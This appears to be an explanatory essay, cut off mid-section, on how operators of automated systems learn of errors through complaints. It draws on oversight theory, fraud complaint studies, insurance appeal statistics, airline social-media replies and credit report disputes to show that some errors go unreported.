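# Complaint-driven error discovery and which AI mistakes get fixed

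## How complaints reveal errors, and where errors go unreported

Complaint-driven error discovery means learning of a system's mistakes mainly through complaints from the people it harmed. Courts, shops and government offices have always worked partly this way, and automated systems now rely on it heavily. Software blocks card payments, scores borrowers, takes down posts, stops benefits and answers questions about medicines, too often for staff to check every case by hand. The bank, agency or company running the software often learns of a wrong decision only when somebody complains.

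When operators learn of errors through complaints, which errors come to light depends on who complains. Many people suspect that operators fix the mistakes that affect people who can reach an audience, either directly or through the press, a politician or a lawyer, and that other mistakes persist. Testing this requires some idea of the steps between a mistake and its repair. Much of the theory about those steps comes from political science, economics and the sociology of law, and is much older than the AI systems.

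### Fire alarms and police patrols

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, named the two basic methods in a study of how the US Congress oversees the agencies that carry out its laws. Under police-patrol oversight, the overseer inspects a sample of decisions whether or not anyone complained. Under fire-alarm oversight, the overseer acts when an affected party raises an alarm. McCubbins and Schwartz disagreed with critics who took Congress's apparent lack of patrolling for neglect. Bawn (1994), in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions*, summarises their argument that a lack of direct monitoring does not prove a lack of control, because the prospect of an alarm is enough to deter some misbehaviour.

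McCubbins's *Abdication or Delegation?*, a later restatement, gives practical reasons for preferring alarms. Legislators who wait for complaints spend little time looking for trouble, know that the trouble matters to some constituent, and can claim credit for fixing it. On patrol, they might find a problem that no voter minds about and gain nothing from the effort.

This is reasonable for someone who has to win elections. McCubbins acknowledges that members of Congress suffer no political harm if participation is patchy or even stacked, since diffuse groups that stay silent when their interests are at stake are unlikely to become an electoral force. Silence therefore helps a legislator judge which harms can safely wait. But an operator who wants to know how often its software is wrong is missing data when the people affected stay silent.

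Some people can also raise complaints more easily than others. Bawn notes that Congress can make an agency easier to approach for the groups it wants to help. Elaborate procedures also favour those who can pay for representation. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996) used a formal model in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* to examine how lopsided information from outside leads to lopsided political control.

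Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) helps explain why some errors go unreported. Hirschman, an economist, divided the responses of dissatisfied people into leaving ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). Exit costs a firm money but gives its managers little idea of what went wrong. Voice gives them that detail, but it takes time, effort and sometimes money. Hirschman's school example, which Lowenstein (2025) retells, shows how exit can weaken voice. When public schools get worse, affluent families move to private ones, and the parents who remain go to board meetings and write letters. Those parents are at a disadvantage because a public school, which does not depend on profit, responds less to complaints, and because the families who left tended to be the influential ones.

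People affected by automated systems also differ in whether they can leave or only complain. A bank customer tired of blocked payments can switch banks, but someone whose benefits a government computer has stopped has no other provider and can only complain. When a user gives up on a chatbot after a bad answer, the company sees slightly lower usage but has no record of which answer was bad.

### From harm to complaint

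To complain, a person must first know there is something to complain about. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) divides the early life of a dispute into naming (recognising that an experience was an injury), blaming (holding someone responsible for it) and claiming (asking that person or organisation for a remedy). Its example is the shipyard worker who installs insulation. For years, such workers took it for granted that they would be short of breath after ten years on the job. Asbestosis became a basis for compensation only when they stopped taking this for granted, and a worker then still had to blame the employer or the manufacturer and claim a remedy.

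Felstiner and colleagues argued that only a small fraction of injuries ever become disputes, and that most of the rest drop out before any court or complaints office could have a record of them. They also saw that these early losses are hard to study, because a researcher who wants to find out which workers are ill without knowing it has to ask about symptoms, and asking changes what the workers know.

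The real route is less tidy than three steps in a row. *The dynamic and iterative pre-dispute phases*, a review of 572 articles that apply or refer to the framework, describes a process that doubles back on itself, in which the involvement of audiences is particularly important. People often learn that they have a grievance by talking to someone else. For working out where errors get lost, though, a straight chain is a fair simplification. Imagine a traffic camera that misreads the letter O on number plates as a zero and so sends fines to the wrong drivers. For complaints to cure the fault, several things have to happen:

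1. A victim notices the harm. (Easy with a fine, much harder with a job application that software quietly filtered out.)
2. The victim attributes it to a mistake, and not to bad luck or to something they did.
3. The victim complains.
4. Somebody with the power to act hears the complaint and takes it seriously.
5. The operator corrects the case.
6. The operator corrects the rule.

Naming, blaming and claiming cover the first three steps. The fourth depends partly on credibility, because people who raise alarms usually have a stake in the outcome. Bawn says they can still be believable if they took a costly step to report, have a reputation to lose by lying, or have interests known to match the overseer's. An organised group that expects to return next year has such a reputation, unlike a stranger with one complaint. Alarms raised too often may also be ignored. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*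 (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) describes research on appeal courts in which a judge who dissents too readily, hoping to draw in the Supreme Court, risks having the Court ignore the signal.

Steps five and six are easy to confuse, and an operator can stop anywhere between them. Cancelling one driver's fine is an individual correction, which fixes one person's outcome and leaves the system unchanged. Adding that driver's plate to a list of plates exempt from fines is a narrow patch, which stops one reported output or protects one named person but leaves the cause in place. Teaching the camera to tell O from zero is a systemic correction, a change to the rule, data or model that removes the error for everyone it affects. Ananny (2022), in *Seeing Like an Algorithmic Error*, argues that choosing among such responses partly means choosing how to describe the fault. An operator that calls the mistaken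 fine a quirk will debug it privately and on its own timetable, whereas people who show that it is part of a pattern can demand a remedy for everyone.

### Two groups with the same error rate

Small differences at each step multiply. Suppose groups A and B each receive 20,000 decisions from the same system, and 5% of the decisions in each group are wrong, or 1,000 errors per group. The chances below are invented but not outlandish.

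| Step | Chance in A | Errors remaining in A | Chance in B | Errors remaining in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | – | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Victim notices | 0.5 | 500 | 0.4 | 400 |
| Victim attributes it to a mistake | 0.6 | 300 | 0.3 | 120 |
| Victim complains | 0.3 | 90 | 0.1 | 12 |
| Operator hears the complaint | 0.5 | 45 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

The complaint rate, the number of complaints divided by the number of people harmed, is 9% in A and 1.2% in B. After the last step, the operator has received an average of 45 complaints from A and about one from B. Researchers have measured real complaint rates for some kinds of harm, such as fraud.

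Now let the operator open an investigation once it has heard five complaints from a group. If people complain independently of one another, the number heard roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an average of λ, the chance of hearing fewer than five is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24).

For B, where λ is 1.2, this is about 0.992, so B triggers an investigation less than 1% of the time. For A, where λ is 45, the chance of falling short of five is negligible.

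Worse, the operator will probably draw the wrong conclusion from its own files. It sees 45 problems in 20,000 decisions about A and one in 20,000 about B, and infers that the system fails A far more often. Even if all 20,000 decisions about B were wrong, the operator could expect only 24 complaints, about half the number it receives from A, so A would still appear to fare worse.

The example also helps show which changes to the process would do the most good. If the operator took B's complaints as seriously as A's, raising their chance of a hearing from 0.1 to 0.5, it would hear six on average and would investigate about 71% of the time. If it instead improved its complaints desk for everyone and doubled the chance of a hearing in both groups, it would hear 90 complaints from A rather than 45, but only 2.4 from B rather than 1.2, and B's complaints would still trigger an investigation only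 about one time in ten. Felstiner and colleagues suspected that efforts to widen access to the courts have a similar effect, because help that arrives late in the process goes to people who have already got that far, and so may accentuate the inequality of the earlier stages.

Two assumptions may make B's position look worse than it is. The first is that the complaint count restarts with each batch of decisions. An operator that kept a running total would eventually reach five complaints from B, but only after roughly 4,200 errors, compared with about 111 for A.

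The other assumption, that an investigation prompted by A does nothing for B, matters more. If one fault causes the errors in both groups and the operator makes a systemic correction, A's complaints help B too, even though nobody in B was heard. If the faults differ, or the operator makes only individual corrections, B gets nothing. Individual corrections also do little for A as a whole, since 955 of its 1,000 errors would remain even if the operator fixed every case it heard about.

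### Silent errors

Silent errors produce no complaint because nobody noticed them, somebody gained from them, or the victim did not speak up. Ananny gives a clear example of an unnoticed error. The airline TUI used software that classed every passenger registered as "Miss" as a child, and so assumed a weight of about 77 pounds instead of 152. This made the aircraft's calculated weight wrong, but passengers had no way of seeing the error. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch uncovered it in 2021.

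Errors also go unreported when they favour the person affected. Cameron and Gordon compare this to exam marking, where students complain to the professor about a teaching assistant's unexpectedly low grades but never about unexpectedly high ones. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) builds an economic model around this asymmetry. In the model, an official must grant or refuse a benefit with only an imperfect signal of whether the claimant qualifies. The claimant knows whether they qualify and may complain after seeing the decision. A superior then investigates with some probability and penalises the official if the decision was wrong. Because a claimant who wrongly receives the benefit won't complain, an official who fears investigation has a reason to grant it even when the evidence suggests the claimant doesn't qualify.

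In a hypothetical example, a benefits office wrongly refuses 100 people and wrongly approves another 100. All its complaints are about refusals, so it loosens its rule, and then wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly approves 200. Complaints fall by half, which pleases the managers, but total errors rise from 200 to 250.

Some evidence suggests that officials respond to pressure from complaints. Prendergast (2001), in *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector*, found that Los Angeles Police Department officers appear to have reacted to increased oversight by doing less to fight crime, to avoid being investigated. Suspects whom officers wrongly let go do not file complaints about the error.

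Organisations push back against the pressure towards leniency. In Prendergast's model, a superior who understands the problem deliberately ignores some legitimate complaints and checks more of the cases in which nobody complained. Both steps make an honest refusal less risky for the official, but they also mean that the organisation corrects too few wrongful refusals, so the overall bias in oversight can run against claimants. Some mistaken favours are also discovered without a complaint, as when a bank lends to someone who cannot repay and the payments stop. The pressure towards leniency should be strongest where the losses from mistaken favours fall on people too scattered to notice them, such as taxpayers.

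### What an overturn rate can prove

Where a system allows appeals, the overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. It doesn't measure the accuracy of all the system's decisions. Suppose an insurer issues 1,000 denials, patients appeal 10 of them, and the insurer reverses 8. The overturn rate is 80%, but this doesn't show that most of the denials were wrong, because patients didn't appeal the other 990.

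Suppose patients appeal 10 of an insurer's 1,000 denials and the insurer reverses 8. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, these numbers can't show how many of the 1,000 denials were wrong, because nobody has reviewed the other 990. The true error rate could be anywhere from 0.8%, if all 990 were right, to 99.8%, if all 990 were wrong. In general, if patients appeal a share s of denials and the insurer correctly decides every appeal, reversing a share v of them, the true error rate is between s × v and 1 − s × (1 − v). Narrowing that range requires outside knowledge of why people appeal. If they appeal mainly when their case is strong, the unappealed denials are probably correct more often than the appealed ones. But if appeals depend mainly on whether patients have the energy, or a doctor willing to do the paperwork, the two groups may have similar error rates.

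Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the US public health insurance programme for older and disabled people, is a large real-world example. Its insurers require approval before treatment, known as prior authorization, for many costly services, and some use artificial intelligence to review the requests. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, gives the latest full set of figures that includes the number of appeals. In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total. Patients or their providers appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

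With those shares, the formula puts the proportion of wrong denials between about 9% and about 98%. Even the 9% is somewhat uncertain because, as KFF cautions, a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked some document, in which case the insurer's original denial was defensible given the information it had. At one insurer, Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, patients appealed 1.6% of denials and won 51% of those appeals, which gives a range almost as wide as in the invented case.

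Between 2019 and 2024, the share of denials that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the overturn rate stayed above 80% every year. If the people with the strongest cases had been appealing all along, the additional appeals should have been weaker and lowered the overturn rate noticeably. This is only a hint that many unappealed denials would be overturned, because the mix of treatments and denials may also have changed, and the published data have no breakdown by service.

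The overturn rate can be high even when the minimum error rate that appeals prove is low. In traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, 63.9% of appeals over medical equipment and supplies succeeded in 2022, according to KFF. But people appealed only 1.5% of those denials, so appeals proved about 1% of them wrong. For non-emergency ambulance transport, only 26.3% of appeals succeeded, but people appealed 19.6% of denials, so appeals proved about 5% wrong. Ranking the two services by overturn rate would put equipment far ahead, even though appeals proved a smaller share of its denials wrong. Appeals also can't reveal errors among the 48.7 million Medicare Advantage requests that insurers approved in full in 2024, because patients have no reason to appeal an approval.

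KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard (non-urgent) requests and reversed 67% of the denials that people appealed. The drop from 80.7% may not reflect a real change, because the new figures exclude smaller insurers and urgent appeals and are weighted by enrolment.

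Insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43% in the marketplace plans set up under the Affordable Care Act. The higher rate in Medicare Advantage may not mean that its insurers' first decisions are wrong more often. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, and the health department's inspector general has suggested that this may lead insurers to look harder at the first appeal. The other two programmes have no automatic review.

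The 2025 data can't be used to calculate even the wide range that the 2024 figures allow, because the rules for the new data require insurers to publish percentages but not the number of appeals. KFF notes that an insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals does not have to disclose whether it rejected them all or never received one.

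## Who complains and who is answered: fraud victims and airline passengers

As with the invented groups A and B, an agency that counts complaints by neighbourhood cannot tell whether a quiet neighbourhood has few victims or many who keep quiet. The count mixes two quantities:

complaints per resident = victims per resident × complaints per victim.

Researchers run into the same problem. *Which Communities Complain to Policymakers* (Raval, 2019) describes two earlier studies of complaint records. One found that areas with more graduates, more older people and more Hispanic residents complain more, while the other found the opposite on all three. The results could differ because of who received the complaints, what they were about, or how many people in each area had something to complain about. Researchers can separate readiness to complain from bad treatment only by also counting the victims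 who did not complain.

### Nine frauds with a list of victims

Devesh Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), got around this by using the customer databases of companies involved in consumer protection cases. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace* (Raval 2018) covers nine completed cases and treats everyone on the companies' customer lists as a victim. It matches those lists to complaints about the same companies in Consumer Sentinel, a database that pools complaints made to government agencies and to private bodies such as the non-profit Better Business Bureaus.

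| Case | Type of scheme | Average loss | Victims | Complaints per 1,000 victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B | Not disclosed | $40–90 | 12,311,307 | 0.35 |
| Ideal | Payday loan applications | $30–40 | 2,010,169 | 0.70 |
| SimplePure | Dietary supplements | $90 | 681,124 | 0.95 |
| WinFixer | Computer security | $60 | 304,493 | 3.5 |
| Platinum | Payday loan applications | $110 | 69,576 | 7.3 |
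| AdvStrategy | Business opportunity | $2,200 | 11,361 | 28.3 |
| Guidance | Business coaching | $1,600–8,000 | 6,696 | 28.8 |
| PHLG | Money transfers for impostors | $500 | 2,641 | 109.4 |
| MoneyNow | Business opportunity | $2,800 | 1,801 | 143.8 |

The nine schemes had about 15.4 million victims and drew just under 9,000 complaints, or roughly one for every 1,700 victims. These figures exclude complaints made only to the company, which surveys find are much more common. Still, an agency that relies on complaints would have heard from about one victim in 2,900 in Case B and, at best, one in seven in MoneyNow.

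Complaint rates were 10 to 100 times as high where people lost thousands of dollars as where they lost tens. It makes sense for a victim not to spend an hour on a form over $35, but the resulting complaints give the agency a distorted picture of where the money went. Ideal took roughly $60 million to $80 million from its victims and drew around 20 complaints per million dollars lost, while MoneyNow took about $5 million and drew about 50 per million. An error that costs many people a small amount each can therefore easily go unnoticed.

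### Whose complaints are missing

Raval had the victims' addresses but not their race, so the comparison is between places. It covers 28,604 zip codes (US postal areas) and estimates how each area's characteristics relate to its number of victims per resident and, separately, to its number of complaints per resident. If a characteristic has a coefficient β_V in the model for victims and β_C in the model for complaints, then raising it by one unit multiplies the complaint rate by

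e^(β_C − β_V).

When a characteristic affects both equally, the exponent is zero and the complaint rate stays the same. As the Black share of an area's population rises from 0% to 100%, with income, education, age and several other factors held constant, the complaint rate falls by 61%. If 1,000 victims in an area with no Black residents made ten complaints, 1,000 victims in an otherwise similar all-Black area would make about four. For the same rise in the Hispanic share, the complaint rate falls by 43%.

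Those percentages come from the October 2018 draft, and they changed between versions. *New report* (2018), by the consumer group Consumer Action, quotes 44% and 36% from the same study. The abstract of *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace* published in *Marketing Science* gives the same conclusion but no percentages. Raval and a co-author later summarized the published result by saying that residents of heavily Black and Latino areas were about half as likely to complain as residents of heavily white ones. "About half" is probably the safest figure to use.

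The pattern is fairly consistent across very different frauds. Complaints fell by an estimated 49% to 88% as an area's Black share rose in eight of the nine cases, and by 38% to 73% as its Hispanic share rose in seven of the nine, though not every estimate was statistically significant. The main exception was PHLG, where the fall with the Black share was small and could have been chance. In that case, 90% of the complaints went to Western Union or MoneyGram, the firms that had sent the money. It would be worth testing whether people in Black areas complain more readily to a company they have just dealt with, since one case can't show this.

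Comparing places also can't show which residents complained. Some complaints from a heavily Black area will have come from white residents, and the model can't separate these from complaints by Black residents.

### Lack of information or lack of trust

Raval tested several explanations for the gap. One is that victims in some areas are less likely to know that they were defrauded, or where to report it. If this were the cause, the gap should shrink when losses are large, because a person who has paid $2,000 for a business that never appeared should notice and has a good reason to find out where to complain.

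The gap in complaint rates did not narrow for Black areas when losses were larger. As an area's Black share rose, the complaint rate fell by 52% in the five small-loss cases and by 80% in the three cases with losses of thousands. As the Hispanic share rose, it fell by 76% and 47%, respectively, so that gap may have narrowed, but it was still substantial.

One weakness of the test is that people can notice a loss without recognising a fraud. Raval's own 2019 paper points out that victims of pyramid schemes may blame their lack of ability, without realising that the scheme's structure meant almost everyone would lose. Buyers of worthless business coaching could do the same. In the terms of Felstiner and colleagues, they would have named their injury, but they would have blamed themselves for it. If such self-blame is more common in some places than others, a gap in understanding could remain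 even when the loss is very large.

The other explanations concern trust. In the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, 39% of non-Hispanic white respondents said that most people can be trusted, compared with 16% of Black and 17% of Hispanic respondents. Distrust of government fits the data less well, because Black and Hispanic respondents were, if anything, slightly more likely than white respondents to say that most government administrators can be trusted to do what is best for the country.

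People who avoid the government might still complain to the Better Business Bureaus, so Raval compared the two destinations. The fall with the Black share was 82% for complaints to government and 51% for complaints to the Bureaus, which looks like some support for distrust of government. But the mix of destinations varied a lot from case to case. In the Ideal case, where complaints were split almost evenly, the falls were 70% and 63%, close enough that the difference could be chance. (Some people may also take the Bureaus for a government agency.)

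Poverty doesn't account for the gap either. The decline associated with a higher Black share of residents was 61% in areas with a median household income of $30,000 and 66% in areas with $100,000. Language barriers and fear of immigration enforcement don't appear to explain the gap either, though the estimates are rather imprecise. The decline associated with a higher Hispanic share appeared where few residents were foreign-born and reversed where half were.

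Raval's remaining explanation is a broader alienation from society. Reporting a fraud mostly helps strangers, so people who feel shut out have less reason to take the trouble. Raval describes the evidence for this as limited. It comes largely from ruling out other explanations, and nobody asked the victims in these cases whom they trusted.

### More complaints per resident, fewer per victim

Agencies often receive more complaints from Black neighbourhoods than from white ones, even when victims there are less likely to complain. In the Ideal case, the company bought people's payday loan applications and charged their bank accounts without providing any service. Majority-Black zip codes had 162% more victims per resident than the national average, but only 82% more complaints per resident. Complaints per victim were therefore about 31% below average (1.82 / 2.62 ≈ 0.69).

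The same pattern seems to hold nationally. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for financial products, matched nearly a million complaints from 2018 to 2020 to census tracts (small statistical neighbourhoods). The CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* (2021) reports that residents of tracts that are at least 95% Black filed about twice as many complaints per person as residents of tracts that are at most 5% Black. Residents of tracts with incomes at or below 40% of their area's median filed around 30% more than residents of tracts near the median.

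Neighbourhoods also differed in what they complained about. Whiter and richer neighbourhoods complained more about taking out loans, while poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black and Hispanic residents complained more about credit reports, identity theft and the handling of overdue debts. *Serving Communities of Color* (Wei, Méndez and colleagues, 2021) found that in the wider Sentinel database, 21% of reports from majority-Black areas in 2020 were about credit bureaus, the companies that compile credit reports, compared with about 5% from majority-white areas.

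These findings count against the suspicion that only well-connected people get their complaints into the files. Heavily Black neighbourhoods would rank near the top for CFPB complaints per resident. But the bureau's brief has no count of the people who had a problem, so it can't show what share of them complained.

Raval's remedy is to weight complaints by zip code. Each zip code's weight is its predicted number of victims divided by its predicted number of complaints, scaled so that the median zip code has a weight of 1. The median majority-Black zip code has a weight of 1.97, so a complaint from there counts about double. In Los Angeles, complaints from Malibu and Santa Monica have weights below 1, while those from South Central and East LA have weights above 2.

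In Raval's 2019 analysis, all-Black areas filed 7% more fraud complaints per resident than areas with no Black residents, other things equal, but had an estimated 161% more victims after the weighting adjustment. All-Hispanic areas filed 47% fewer complaints but had an estimated 6% more victims. An agency relying on raw complaint counts would see almost no difference for all-Black areas and would wrongly conclude that all-Hispanic areas had fewer victims.

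Raval advises caution about these estimates because they assume that what held in nine cases holds for fraud in general. Even with better estimates, a scam that nobody in South Central has reported would still have a weighted total of zero there, because weighting only changes how much each existing complaint counts.

### Making it easier to complain

An agency can also try to raise the number of complaints it gets. In surveys, only about 5% of people affected by fraud say they complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureaus, and the FTC's old online form probably discouraged some of the rest. People could not describe what had happened to them until the sixth of its seven steps. One of the first screens had a notice that the FTC could not resolve individual complaints, which made many users feel they were wasting their time.

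On 22 October 2020 the FTC replaced its old complaint form with a two-step form that asks for the story near the start and tells people that their report will help protect their community. In *Amplifying Consumers’ Voice*, Grosz and Raval (2024) compared daily complaints in the 60 days before and after the switch to see whether they jumped that day. The FTC had not announced the change in advance, so a jump would be hard to attribute to anything else.

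Online complaints rose by 28%, while complaints by telephone and to other organisations did not change significantly. The number of visitors to the site didn't rise either, so the increase came from people who would previously have started the form and given up.

Complaints rose by 31% among white people, 27% among Black people, 24% among Latino people and 34% among Asian people, with race inferred from complainants' names. When Grosz and Raval also used location to estimate race, the increases were 20% for Black people, 22% for Latino people and 32% for white people. The racial gap did not close under either method. This resembles the earlier invented example of groups A and B, in which improving the complaints desk for everyone most helped the group already using it. It also fits Raval's view that the gap is due more to alienation than to awkward forms.

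Some of the evidence is more encouraging. Complaints became 36% shorter and easier to read, which may mean that more people who were less confident writers were filing them. The average of Raval's weights among complainants rose by about 9%, so more complaints were coming from the kinds of places that had complained least. This is compatible with an unchanged racial gap because the weights also reflect income, household size and other characteristics. The increase might also partly reflect better record-keeping, since more people gave their zip code on the new form. The comparison measures only the immediate change, so it doesn't show whether the FTC's later work with legal aid groups in poorer areas had a larger effect.

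### Estimating silence from duplicate reports

Victim lists like Raval's are rare, but researchers can estimate under-reporting another way when several people can see the same problem, such as a fallen branch blocking a pavement. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2024) applied this method to more than 100,000 reports that New Yorkers made through 311, the city's line for non-emergency problems.

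A city doesn't know when a branch fell, so it can't measure how long the first report took. But after the first report, any further reports of the same branch before a crew deals with it show how readily people in that area report things. If reports arrive at random at a steady rate, the rate is the same before and after the first report. The estimate is the number of duplicate reports divided by the total time that known problems stayed open.

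In an invented example, neighbourhoods A and B each have 100 reported branches, and crews reach each branch two days after the first report, which gives 200 branch-days of observation in each place. In that time, people file 40 duplicate reports in A and 10 in B. The reporting rates are 0.2 per branch per day in A and 0.05 in B, so the average wait for a first report is 5 days in A and 20 in B.

If a neighbour drags aside any branch that nobody has reported within ten days, the chance that a branch goes unreported is e^(−0.2 × 10), or about 14%, in A and e^(−0.05 × 10), or about 61%, in B. If the city knows of 100 reported branches in each place, A must have had about 116 branches and B about 254, more than twice as many.

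Using this approach, Liu and colleagues found that how quickly residents reported problems differed substantially between neighbourhoods, along socioeconomic lines. The method depends on people behaving the same way after the first report as before it. If residents don't report a fallen branch because an app shows that someone else already has, the city will underestimate their readiness to report. The method also requires problems that more than one person can see. It works well for branches and potholes, which a city could also find with cameras, but poorly for a refused loan or a wrongly stopped benefit, which usually only the victim knows about.

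### Whose complaints airlines answer

A complaint also has to reach somebody who will act on it. In February 2010 the filmmaker Kevin Smith told 1.6 million Twitter followers that Southwest Airlines had removed him from a flight for being too fat. Southwest replied within 16 minutes. Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann, in *When Social Media Delivers Customer Service* (2018), asked whether the airline would have replied as quickly, or at all, to a passenger with fewer followers.

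Researchers collected more than three million tweets sent to seven large US airlines between September 2014 and May 2015, and used lists of typical phrases to pick out 173,662 first complaints. The airlines answered 46% of them. American Airlines replied most often, to 57%, and Southwest least often, to 36%. For complaints that got a reply, the average wait ranged from about nine minutes at JetBlue to nearly four hours at Southwest. The 46% figure is slightly uncertain because the researchers checked a sample by hand and found that about 15% of the supposed complaints were something else.

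Passengers with more followers were more likely to get a reply, and those who got one were more likely to get it quickly. The statistical model treated the decision to reply and the delay as linked, and it controlled for the airline, the day of the week, how busy the airline's team was, retweets, offensive language and the type of problem. Passengers with many followers and those with few complained about much the same things, so subject matter probably doesn't explain the result. Airlines were also less likely to reply when a complaint named a partner organisation, such as the supplier of in-flight wifi, possibly because they expected the partner to deal with it.

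With this many complaints, even a small advantage would be statistically detectable, so the direction of the effect does not prove that it is large. The typical complainant had about 180 followers, and the most popular had more than 15 million. The airline's treatment of the most popular complainant tells us little about how it treats someone with 500 followers compared with someone with 100.

The reason for the advantage is also uncertain. An airline might have a policy of putting influential customers first, and some customer service software could already sort people by an online influence score. Even without a policy, staff who expect trouble if a complaint spreads will learn to deal first with the people most able to spread it. In *Fast and fair*, Rui and Seidmann (2018) observe that companies generally deny or avoid discussing such favouritism, and suggest that some may practise it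 without realising. The researchers also surveyed complainants about their spending and found no evidence that popular passengers are better customers, which would have been an innocent explanation for the advantage.

Follower counts weren't randomly assigned, so some other difference between passengers could still explain who gets a reply. For instance, popular users might write in a way that invites a reply and that the model's categories miss. Public tweets also don't show whether passengers ignored on Twitter got help by phone.

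They also don't show whether a reply solved anything. In a companion study of one large airline, *Whose and What Social Media Complaints Have Happier Resolutions* (2017), Gunarathne, Rui and Seidmann sent questions to 1,500 recent complainants and found that the more influential ones were more satisfied with how the exchange ended. Better treatment could explain this, but the researchers acknowledge that temperament could too, since cheerful people tend to be more popular and may be easier to please.

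Complaining in public can also work for people who are not famous. In 2014 Lauren Munhoven, who lived on an island in Alaska, spent an hour on the phone with General Motors about a recalled car, and its agents kept telling her to take it to a dealer. After she tweeted about it, the company agreed to pay $600 to ship the car to the nearest dealer, about 300 miles away, and to cover a rental car. This fixed her case, but unless General Motors also changed what its agents told callers, the next owner on an island would have had to complain too.

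## Errors in American credit reports

Three companies, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion (the "credit bureaus"), collect records of how Americans repay their debts and sell them to lenders. Nobody can opt out or take their file to a competitor. In Hirschman's terms there is no exit, so a person with a wrong report can only complain.

Credit bureaus get their records from "furnishers", which are the banks, card companies, debt collectors and other firms that report on their customers. A bureau matches each record to a person and adds it to that person's credit report, a list of accounts, balances, missed payments and debts in collection. A formula then turns the list into a credit score, most often a FICO score, which usually runs from 300 to 850. Lenders use the score to decide whether to lend and at what interest rate, and many landlords, insurers and employers also use credit information.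 Because the formula treats every entry as true, somebody else's unpaid loan on a person's report lowers the score as if that person had stopped paying.

Matching is one source of such mistakes. *Automated Injustice Redux* (Wu, Best and Mancini, 2019), a report from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, describes bureaus accepting a match on seven of the nine digits of a Social Security number. If any seven digits will do, every number has 2,997 near-matches (81 that differ in one digit and 2,916 that differ in two). With about 208 million people in the system, roughly 600 would have one of those numbers, and the bureau has to tell them apart by name and other details. Wu and colleagues think the bureaus match loosely on purpose, because the lenders who buy reports would rather see a false debt than miss a real one.

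The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 requires credit bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to make reports as accurate as possible, but it leaves consumers to find many of the errors. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, a company that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so, and must explain that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute anything inaccurate. This notice helps people find errors, usually after the errors have already harmed them. People who haven't applied for credit recently have little reason to check their reports.

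### What happens to a dispute

The credit report of Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, listed a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score had dropped by roughly 85 points, which put at risk her plan to move with her disabled father into a more accessible home. In a March 2026 investigation, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica described her attempts to get the loan removed.

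Sheppard first disputed the loan directly with the bureaus. A bureau that receives a dispute generally has 30 days to investigate it reasonably and must consider all the relevant information the consumer supplied. Wu and colleagues report that a worker, often at an overseas contractor, typically picks a two- or three-digit code for the dispute in e-OSCAR, a system the bureaus set up to exchange disputes with furnishers. The bureaus use the same four or five codes more than 80% of the time, and only a minority of disputes include any text, which runs to a line or two at most. A code meaning "not my account" would look the same for a stolen identity, a mixed-up file or an ex-husband's loan.

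The system sends the code to the furnisher on a standard form, and the furnisher compares the form with its own computer records. If those records caused the error, they will still contain it, so the furnisher replies that it has verified the debt. The bureau accepts that reply without checking it independently and tells the consumer the result. Critics call this practice "parroting".

This account comes from an advocacy group, and many of its details date from the group's first study in 2009. Regulators have since forced changes, including through a 2015 settlement between the bureaus and more than 30 state attorneys general. But Wu and colleagues still found the same basic weaknesses in 2019, and ProPublica's later reporting on Sheppard fits their description. After two direct disputes failed, she complained through the CFPB in June 2025. All three bureaus replied that they had verified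 the debt as hers, without addressing her documents. In December she sent another dispute by certified mail, with a letter from the loan's account manager confirming that she wasn't responsible. TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her.

The number of staff helps explain such replies. In 2021 TransUnion had 171 workers responding to disputes that covered 38 million items. If each worker put in 2,000 hours that year, this would leave about 32 seconds per item. (Software presumably dealt with many of them, and TransUnion says it has since added staff, without giving a number.)

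Some disputes also fail for legal reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) objects to court decisions that excuse bureaus from correcting an error if they can describe the dispute as legal, or the inaccuracy as not "objective and verifiable". Even a successful dispute may only remove one debt from one file. If the bureau doesn't change the matching rule that put the debt there, the debt can reappear.

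### An independent count of errors

Disputes can't show how many credit reports are wrong, for the same reason that insurance appeals can't show how many denials are wrong. The best independent measure comes from an FTC study ordered by Congress, with results published in 2012. According to the FTC, researchers selected a sample of 1,001 people that matched the general public in demographics and credit scores. A study associate reviewed each person's credit reports with them, 2,968 in all, and helped them identify possible errors. Participants then disputed the errors that could affect their credit standing, and the company behind FICO scores recalculated their scores.

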